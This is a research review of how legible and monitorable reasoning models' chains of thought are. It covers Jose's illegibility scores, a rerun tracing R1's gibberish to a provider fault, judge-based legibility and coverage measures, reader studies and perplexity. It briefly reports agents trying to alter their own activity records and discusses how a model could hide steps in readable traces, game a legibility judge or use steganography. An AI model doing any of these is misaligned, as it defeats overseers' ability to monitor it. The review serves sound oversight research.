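### Fourteen models and one judge

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared the traces of 14 models. R1 answered the first 100 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, three times each and without the usual multiple-choice options. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded each trace from 1 to 9, with higher scores for less legible text.

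R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and R1 averaged 4.30. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 3.78. All three often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then wrote coherent final responses. One R1 trace about the number of possible products of a reaction contains the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one, different fates" and ends with the answer 2.

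Anthropic's Claude models wrote noticeably more legible traces. Their training might explain this, since participants in the discussion of R1-Zero report that Anthropic directly rewarded the wording of traces in models before Claude 4.5. Later models learned from those traces. Companies have also rewarded traces by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the models grading answers could also see the reasoning in some OpenAI training runs, and that Anthropic has made the same error. A readable trace is therefore weak evidence that training on final answers alone preserves ordinary language.

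Jose also found that traces were less legible on harder questions and in larger models trained in the same way. If this holds, overseers would have the most trouble reading traces on the tasks where they most need to read them.

Jose tested whether the illegible text contributed to the answers by cutting traces off where their legibility fell past a threshold and making the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. The removed text therefore seems to have been useful, but this doesn't show that the strange words themselves helped. Cutting a trace short also removes any ordinary reasoning that came later and leaves the model less text in which to work towards an answer.

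Jose considers several explanations for the strange text. It might be steganography, in which a model hides information in text that appears to mean something else or nothing. It might consist of vestigial tokens, which remain because they happened to accompany correct answers during training. Or it might be some other artefact of training.

### The same experiment through another provider

A simpler explanation for R1's illegible reasoning is that the company running the model may have set it up badly. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies, and all the requests in the main R1 experiment went to a provider called Targon.

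A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, had used R1 extensively and found its traces long but fluent. However, some providers' versions occasionally produced "token soup", which looked almost as if the model were picking tokens at random. Jose's examples looked the same. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's experiment with the same code and questions, but used the provider Novita.

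| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Partially correct answers | 23% | 31% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

The Targon figures are nostalgebraist's calculations from Jose's stored results. Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of traces scored 7 or more, and nostalgebraist could not explain the difference. Both figures are far above Novita's, since no Novita trace scored more than 5.

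Jose had recalled that the providers returning legible traces were the ones marked as running a compressed, or quantized, copy of R1. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but can make it perform worse. If Novita's copy had been the degraded one, its legible traces would be weak evidence about the original model. But both providers appear to have used the same 8-bit format, and Novita's version answered more questions correctly.

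The difference in accuracy was largest where Targon's traces were worst. On questions whose three Targon traces had an average score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. A fault in Targon's copy would explain this much better than the idea that the gibberish was an efficient private language that Novita's copy had lost.

Nostalgebraist did not identify what was wrong at Targon, and could not compare either version with DeepSeek's own because the company no longer offers R1. Jose also reported that responses were coherent even after illegible reasoning, which a serving fault explains less well. Nostalgebraist had seen token soup in final responses as well as in traces, and a fault that scrambles tokens would have to be intermittent to garble only the reasoning.

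Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose said it had been a mistake to rely on OpenRouter's labels, and that testing each provider's accuracy first would have shown which ones were running R1 properly. Jose thought the provider probably mattered less for the results on Qwen models, which include QwQ, but was not confident about this.

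Jose argued that illegible reasoning might still be useful despite the wrong answers, because a model might reason better with gibberish than with no further text, and better still in plain English. Nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the gibberish was worse than legible reasoning would have been. Jose had also generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and accuracy, although legible traces were more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

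Automatic scores such as perplexity can't show why a trace is illegible. A trace full of random tokens will have high perplexity whether the model learned to write that way or a provider configured it badly. The score describes the text correctly in both cases, but it is evidence about how the model reasons only in the first.

### What the judge counts as illegible

The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-4o gave three of Novita's traces a 5, the highest score in the re-run. Its explanation for one was that readers might not know SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters. It criticized another for repetitive explanations. But a chemist could read the notation, and repetition isn't gibberish. Jose had heard similar complaints that the judge inflated scores for reasoning that was merely hard to follow, but considered this a smaller problem than the serving fault.

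An average score combines these different faults. Suppose one model's ten traces all score 3 because they are somewhat repetitive, while another model writes eight clear traces that score 1.5 and two gibberish ones that score 9. Both models average 3, but an overseer can read all of the first model's traces and would learn nothing from two of the second's. The share of traces above a high threshold is more informative here, as long as the judge reserves high scores for text that people cannot read.

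*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in openly available models and the limits of using language models to detect it. Its author also had trouble reproducing the R1 results. Different language-model judges gave inconsistent scores, which may have been affected by Chinese words even where those words made sense in context. A bilingual overseer could easily read such a trace, so the score would reflect a mismatch between the trace and an assumed reader. The author considers these scores useful for a first search through many traces, but perhaps too imprecise to show whether the illegible parts help a model reach its answers.

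The same researcher tested that question differently on QwQ, by giving the model complete rather than shortened traces and comparing how often it then answered correctly with its usual accuracy on the same problem. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, which would support Jose's view that illegible text is useful, but the effect disappeared after the researcher controlled for trace length. Longer traces contain more reasoning and more room for strange passages, so illegibility and correct answers can occur together without one causing the other.

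### Scoring legibility and coverage separately

A trace can be readable and still leave out an important step. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, therefore uses a judge to score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning without help. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

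The judge's instructions include worked examples. The question in the table is how long the hypotenuse of a right triangle is if the other sides are 3 and 4.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A complete derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| A complete derivation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| A statement that the model must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A story about swimming in a lake under clouds shaped like the sums | 2 | 2 |
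| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

The researchers deliberately give clear German a score of 0. They assume that the first person to check a trace is the one who wrote the question, and they think an overseer should notice an unexpected change of language anyway. They accept that the rule may be too strict for some tasks, such as translation.

The judge scores only traces from hard questions that the model answered correctly. On an easy question, the model may not need its trace, so the text could be an explanation added for show. When the answer is wrong, the trace may be unclear because the model was confused, which would reflect its ability more than its openness. Wrong turns and wordiness do not lower the score as long as a reader can follow them, so an overseer might need hours to read a trace that Emmons and colleagues would score as perfectly legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility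 of Reasoning Models*, by contrast, penalizes length and backtracking.

The researchers first tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a single chemistry problem. They started with a trace that a person had judged clear and complete. To reduce its legibility, they replaced the explanations with increasingly flowery or meaningless language and finally with random characters. To reduce its coverage, they removed more and more of the derivation. They revised the judge's instructions until its scores matched what they expected, so its success on these examples was partly a result of those revisions.

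A second test used real traces from difficult questions, which the researchers damaged automatically. They encoded some of the text, translated some into an invented language, changed the language every few words, or replaced words with meaningless ones while preserving the grammar. One version imitated the odd style that earlier research had found in real traces. Legibility fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%, depending on the damage. Removing paragraphs or important steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high, which is expected if the two scores measure different things.

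These tests show that the judge detects severe damage. They are much weaker evidence that it can distinguish a slightly awkward trace from a clear one, or that people would agree with its scores.

The researchers then scored five models on four sets of hard problems, including GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. They repeated the scoring with a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in case Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were biased towards its own traces.

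| Model | Legibility, Pro as judge | Legibility, Flash as judge | Coverage, Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

Both judges ranked the models' legibility in the same order, and the researchers consider most of the differences negligible. Still, Qwen3 fell 2.7 points short of a perfect score with one judge and 6.4 with the other, and R1's shortfall also more than doubled. When nearly every trace is legible, the choice of judge can greatly change the apparent number of problems. Both judges come from the same family of models, so they could miss the same problems.

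No trace scored below 2 for legibility. When the judge took off marks, it was usually for repetitive, circular or convoluted reasoning, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Repetition probably wouldn't raise perplexity, and might even lower it.

The coverage scores revealed problems that a fluent style could hide. Some of R1's traces left out most of the necessary calculations. Qwen3's traces sometimes included what appeared to be an unmarked guess at a crucial step, or presented a result as recalled from a textbook. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes gave an answer that did not appear in its trace. An overseer would find each of these traces easy to read but still not learn how to reach the answer. A capable judge may also overlook such gaps, because it can fill in steps that a person would need to see. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's ability helps determine which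 steps a trace can skip without lowering its score.

R1's score of 99.2% seems to conflict with Jose's original results partly because it excludes wrong answers, and 42 of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more ended in wrong answers. Targon's faulty set-up could account for much of the remaining difference. The high score agrees with nostalgebraist's finding that R1 writes legibly when a provider runs it properly. But it doesn't rule out gibberish in failed attempts, and an overseer would want to read those too.

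The researchers advise against training models to optimize for these measures, because a model rewarded for apparent legibility could learn to score well with the judge without making its reasoning easier to check. They did not test models that were trying to hide anything.

### OpenAI's o3 and the models of late 2026

The fault in the R1 experiment doesn't mean that strange reasoning is always a serving error. OpenAI serves o3 itself, yet o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Participants in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours* cite measurements in which "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in OpenAI models' reasoning as in ordinary web text.

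Nostalgebraist considers o3 an exception because traces from many other companies' models are much closer to ordinary English. A researcher who had worked on the study of o3's traces disagreed, arguing that words take on new meanings during training on final answers unless developers intervene, and that other companies may have intervened without saying so. The most repetitive phrases became common only after later safety training, so rewarding correct answers may not have produced them.

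A familiar word used with a new meaning is a harder problem for readers than random tokens, because random tokens are obvious and the new meaning may not slow anyone down. If the reasoning model uses the word often, a scoring model can also predict it from the earlier text, so the word's surprisal will fall even though the reader still doesn't know what it means.

Some later OpenAI models changed language more often. The research organisation Apollo found in tests that about one in 180 of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens (0.55%) were in a non-Latin script, compared with about one in 6,000 for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, so a reader who knew both languages could follow them.

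Newer models have superseded R1, QwQ and o3, and the evidence on models from late 2026 is mostly about monitorability, meaning whether an overseer can catch a model doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in an AISI study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI found a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own activity records, but their reasoning remained transparent when they did.

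A reasoning trace can be less monitorable without being less legible. OpenAI found that training with rewards, and training on text from other models, can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its trace. A model with that ability could leave out an incriminating step and describe everything else in clear English. The trace would score well for legibility and might well have low perplexity, but an overseer reading it would not learn about the omitted step.

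## Reader tests and perplexity scores of reasoning traces

Language models assigned most of the legibility scores for R1 and QwQ. A few researchers have instead asked people to read reasoning traces, or tested whether a weaker model can use them. Others have measured the perplexity of traces, usually to study how models solve problems.

### R1's traces and three alternatives

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate different accounts of how a model reached its answers. Each question was about events that overlapped in time and came with a short list of facts about a person. One or two of those facts determined the answer.

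Four groups of 25 participants saw the same five questions. One group read R1's traces. A second read GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, each under 100 words, and a third read GPT-4o-mini's explanations of R1's answers. The fourth read traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts, so the reasoning was always correct.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about the text from 1 to 5, then rated the workload on a similar scale.

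| | R1's trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but a median of whole-number ratings from 25 people would be a whole number, so they are probably averages.

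R1's traces got the worst ratings on every measure and differed significantly from the program's traces on each. For workload, however, the paper reports no significant difference in mental demand between R1's traces and the summaries (p = 0.055), which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 1.8 points on a five-point scale.

Participants also rated whether they could anticipate the next steps of the reasoning. R1's traces again scored lowest, and the program's scored highest, at 4.82. These ratings show how predictable readers judged the text to be. Bhambri and colleagues did not calculate perplexity, so nobody knows whether a language model would have ranked the four kinds of text in the same order.

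The study doesn't separate length from wording. R1's traces are often very long, and people might have disliked them for that reason alone. The study also collected people's opinions but didn't test their understanding.

The same kinds of text ranked differently as training material. Bhambri and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models on each kind, paired with correct answers. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's traces were among the least useful. A developer who chooses training traces by the accuracy they produce could therefore choose the ones people find hardest to read.

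### The same trace with headings and summaries

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presented R1's reasoning traces in new layouts without changing their wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and wrote a short summary of each phase. One layout showed the phases as blocks and another as a timeline, and both let readers click through to R1's original text.

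Eighteen people each used both layouts and the plain text, with a different problem each time.

| Median result | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |

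Two researchers graded the readers' summaries without knowing which layout each person had used. With only 18 people, a half-point gain is fairly weak evidence of better comprehension. The large improvement in the second row means little, because both layouts displayed the share of checking. The blocks significantly reduced workload compared with plain text, and the timeline significantly improved ease.

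The layouts did not help with every task. Eleven people using plain text correctly found the step at which R1 became confident in its answer, compared with 13 using the blocks and eight using the timeline. Reading time did not differ significantly between formats. Nearly everyone judged correctly whether R1's answer was right, but the problems were easy enough to check without the trace.

In one problem, the task was to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in R1's trace went back over earlier work, as did 88% in a reading-comprehension problem. One participant compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters".

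R1's wording was the same in all three conditions, so its perplexity was also the same. Any benefit to readers came from the headings, summaries and layout, which a perplexity score of the trace does not account for.

*ReFIne* (2025) describes models that write their traces in labelled sections, including ones for the known facts and the plan. Three crowd workers compared traces for each of 80 problems, which ranged from grade-school to competition level. The workers tended to find the *ReFIne* traces easier to follow, and using two language models as judges gave the same result.

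### Can a weaker model finish the work?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito used small language models as readers, which let them test 84,396 traces. The traces came from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests.

They measured length in tokens and in sentences. To measure redundancy, they converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the share of sentences that closely resembled an earlier one. They used a language model to count the steps where a trace backtracked.

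The researchers' main test, which they call transfer utility, was whether a weaker model could continue from part of a trace and reach the correct answer. Suppose a small model gets the right answer 20% of the time after reading a quarter of a trace, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it. Its average is 55%. A trace that leaves the important steps until the end might give 20%, 20%, 20% and 90%, an average of 37.5%. The researchers used many more cut-off points and two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They included only problems that all 12 large models had solved.

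In the table, rank 1 means the most useful to weaker models, the shortest, the least redundant or the least backtracking.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
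| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Longer traces were generally more useful to the weaker models (a correlation of 0.68). More accurate models tended to write less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39), and controlling for length barely changed this. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 share the third-highest accuracy and rank first and third on transfer.

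A weaker model might succeed only because the answer appears early in the trace. The researchers therefore repeated the ranking using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The new ranking mostly matched the original.

R1 ranks third here, although people in Bhambri and colleagues' study rated its traces worst. The tasks were different, but trace length may also help explain the contrast. A long trace mainly gives a small model more worked steps, while it can tire or frustrate a person. Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers and say that legibility for people could differ.

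The researchers also had small models check whether the answers in traces were correct. In mathematics, a checker that flagged an answer as wrong was more often right when the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation across models was about 0.9, both for planted errors and for the models' own mistakes. On science questions, any such relation disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. Small models can redo a line of arithmetic, but verifying a scientific fact takes knowledge they can't get from the trace.

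In their own test with partial traces, Sullivan and Koller had models guess the answer without seeing the question. They counted a guess as successful if it matched the trace's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The traces came from small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models trained on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by imitating written solutions. Rewarding correct answers made the Llama and Gemma traces harder to follow than imitation did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. The untrained Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so it had less need to develop new methods.

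### Perplexities between 1.4 and 2

In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B solve algebra problems step by step, then scored the same traces with four Llama models. The table gives the average perplexity, with the equivalent bits per token in brackets.

| Scoring model | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.68 (0.75) | 1.96 (0.97) |
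| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.72 (0.78) | 1.69 (0.76) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.61 (0.69) | 1.49 (0.58) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.56 (0.64) | 1.42 (0.51) |

These are very low perplexities. Even the largest Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 8 on the news articles in the OneStop study.

Average surprisal cannot fall below zero, so a trace at 0.7 bits per token can drop by at most 0.7 bits per token. At Smith and Levy's slope of 3.75 milliseconds per bit, making every token perfectly predictable would save a reader less than 3 milliseconds per token, or about 13 seconds over 5,000 tokens. Reading those tokens at 300 milliseconds each would take 25 minutes. Trace length varies far more. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, the average trace had 686 tokens for Gemma-3-12B and 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B.

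Perplexity has more room to rise, since a random token can have a very high surprisal. But a long trace can contain a lot of nonsense without having an unusually high perplexity. Suppose 100 of 5,000 tokens are gibberish with a surprisal of 12 bits each, and the others stay at 0.7 bits. Perplexity rises from 1.6 to 1.9, which is still below the 1.96 that the smallest Llama model gave to ordinary wrong traces.

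A missing step might barely change a trace's average surprisal. For example, a trace about a class of 40 students, four of whom are absent, might never state that 36 are present, so that the number 36 appears without explanation in the next calculation. Even if this adds 10 bits to the surprisal of that number, the average over 1,000 tokens rises by only 0.01 bits. Researchers could measure this difference precisely, but they would struggle to attribute it to clarity. By comparison, switching from the largest Llama model to the smallest changes the average for the wrong traces by nearly 0.5 bits.

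Zhou and colleagues' figures come from an ordinary chat model, scored by models of the same family. Traces from specialized reasoning models may be less predictable, and their scores may depend more on the scoring model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares traces for 120 programming-contest problems under seven scoring models. Five of the seven gave significantly higher perplexity to their own traces than to other models' traces, although a model might be expected to predict its own style best.

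Traces recovered from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had relatively high perplexity under every scoring model. Jose's judge had rated Claude traces as more legible than R1's, but the model versions and problems were probably different, so the two results only weakly suggest that a trace can be readable despite high perplexity.

### Training changes the traces and the model

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracks perplexity while a model trains on rewards for correct answers. When the researchers scored new traces with the original base model, perplexity fell as training went on. The scoring model was fixed, so the traces were becoming more predictable. The researchers also scored the base model's early solutions with the model in training. Their perplexity rose, meaning the model was becoming less likely to write them.

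The fall in the first comparison is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's finding that the same type of training can make traces harder to follow. A model that comes to rely on a few stock phrases could produce text that the base model predicts easily, even if those phrases leave out what a reader needs.

Such a model could also drift far from human language. Sullivan and Koller define this drift by how badly the trained model predicts human writing, and a model that assigns high probability only to stock phrases would predict it very badly. Scoring a trace with an ordinary language model instead measures how well a model trained on human writing predicts the trace, so a low perplexity score doesn't rule out large drift.

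### Lower perplexity and correct answers

A low-perplexity trace might at least be more likely to contain a correct solution. Cui, He and colleagues (2025) found such a relation on three kinds of mathematics problem in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave a Llama 3 model worked examples with different steps removed and recorded its performance on new problems.

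The model answered more problems correctly when its solutions had lower perplexity. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.69 for linear equations, −0.85 for time differences and −0.997 for derivatives. When GPT-4o-mini solved the problems, its accuracy also correlated with the perplexities from Llama 3, at between −0.86 and −0.99. The reported p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only about seven to ten versions of the examples.

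Perplexity in this experiment reflects how confident the model is in what it writes. Helpful examples make the model more confident and more accurate. No one read the solutions, so the result is about whether the model succeeds, not whether a person can follow the solutions. These can differ, since a person may easily follow a wrong argument or get lost in a correct one.

The relation doesn't hold everywhere. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, three of the four scoring models gave lower perplexity to the wrong traces than to the correct ones, so an overseer who trusted low-perplexity traces could be trusting wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues compared individual traces, while Cui and colleagues compared different sets of worked examples.

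Cui and colleagues used their finding to shorten reasoning. They repeatedly removed the step whose removal left perplexity lowest, or merged it with a neighbouring step. In the linear-equation examples, this cut seven steps to four, and most models stayed about as accurate. This saves computation, but a person may need a step that a model can do without. In one of their examples, merging replaces the separate calculation of 36 students with "(40-4)*3/4 = 27", which is still correct but leaves the reader slightly more to work out.

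### No direct test with human readers

No published study appears to have compared the perplexity of a reasoning model's traces with people's reading times, comprehension or legibility ratings. The closest evidence on reasoning comes from studies of its quality.

*ROSCOE* (2022) introduces a collection of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, including the perplexity of each step and of the whole text. On one dataset, it compares each score with ten kinds of human judgement using Somers' D, which is 1 when a score always ranks texts in the same order as people do, −1 when the order is always reversed, and 0 when there is no relation. The values for whole-text perplexity ranged from −0.56 to 0.13, so it had no consistent relation to people's judgements of the reasoning.

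*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) used four more datasets with human judgements to test the group of *ROSCOE* scores that includes perplexity. Agreement with the human judgements was between −0.05 and 0.10. A language-model judge did no better, at 0.07 or below, so the poor agreement is not limited to perplexity. People in these studies judged the quality of the reasoning, and poor reasoning can be easy to read. The *ROSCOE* data also predate today's reasoning models.

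Evidence on AI-written prose comes closer to measuring reading effort. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without changing their content, then compared each rewrite with its original.

| | Original | Rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
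| Average surprisal | – | – | −6.5% |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

The rewrites were more predictable to a small language model, but their predicted reading time per word was longer. They used longer and rarer words, which seem to have outweighed the benefit of lower surprisal. Still, the predicted time per word tended to rise less in rewrites where surprisal fell more (a correlation of 0.44).

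Part of the fall in surprisal may come from averaging over tokens instead of words. Long, rare words often split into several tokens, and the later ones are usually easy to predict, which lowers the average.

The reading times are also predictions, because nobody read the rewrites. Cekini and colleagues trained a model on eye-tracking records, including those from OneStop, to estimate how long people would spend on each word. On texts outside its training data, its estimate of the average time per word was off by about 15 milliseconds, over four times the difference between the originals and the rewrites. Random errors should mostly cancel out across 496 pairs. But the model was trained only on texts written by people, so it could be consistently wrong about AI-written text, and that error would not cancel out.

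Researchers could run a small test on reasoning traces using the texts from Bhambri and colleagues' study, which readers have already rated and a language model could score for perplexity in minutes. But a summary differs from a raw trace in length, content and wording, so even a clear result would be hard to interpret. A better experiment would give people two versions of the same trace, with the same steps and similar length but different perplexity, and record how long they take and whether they can find a planted error.
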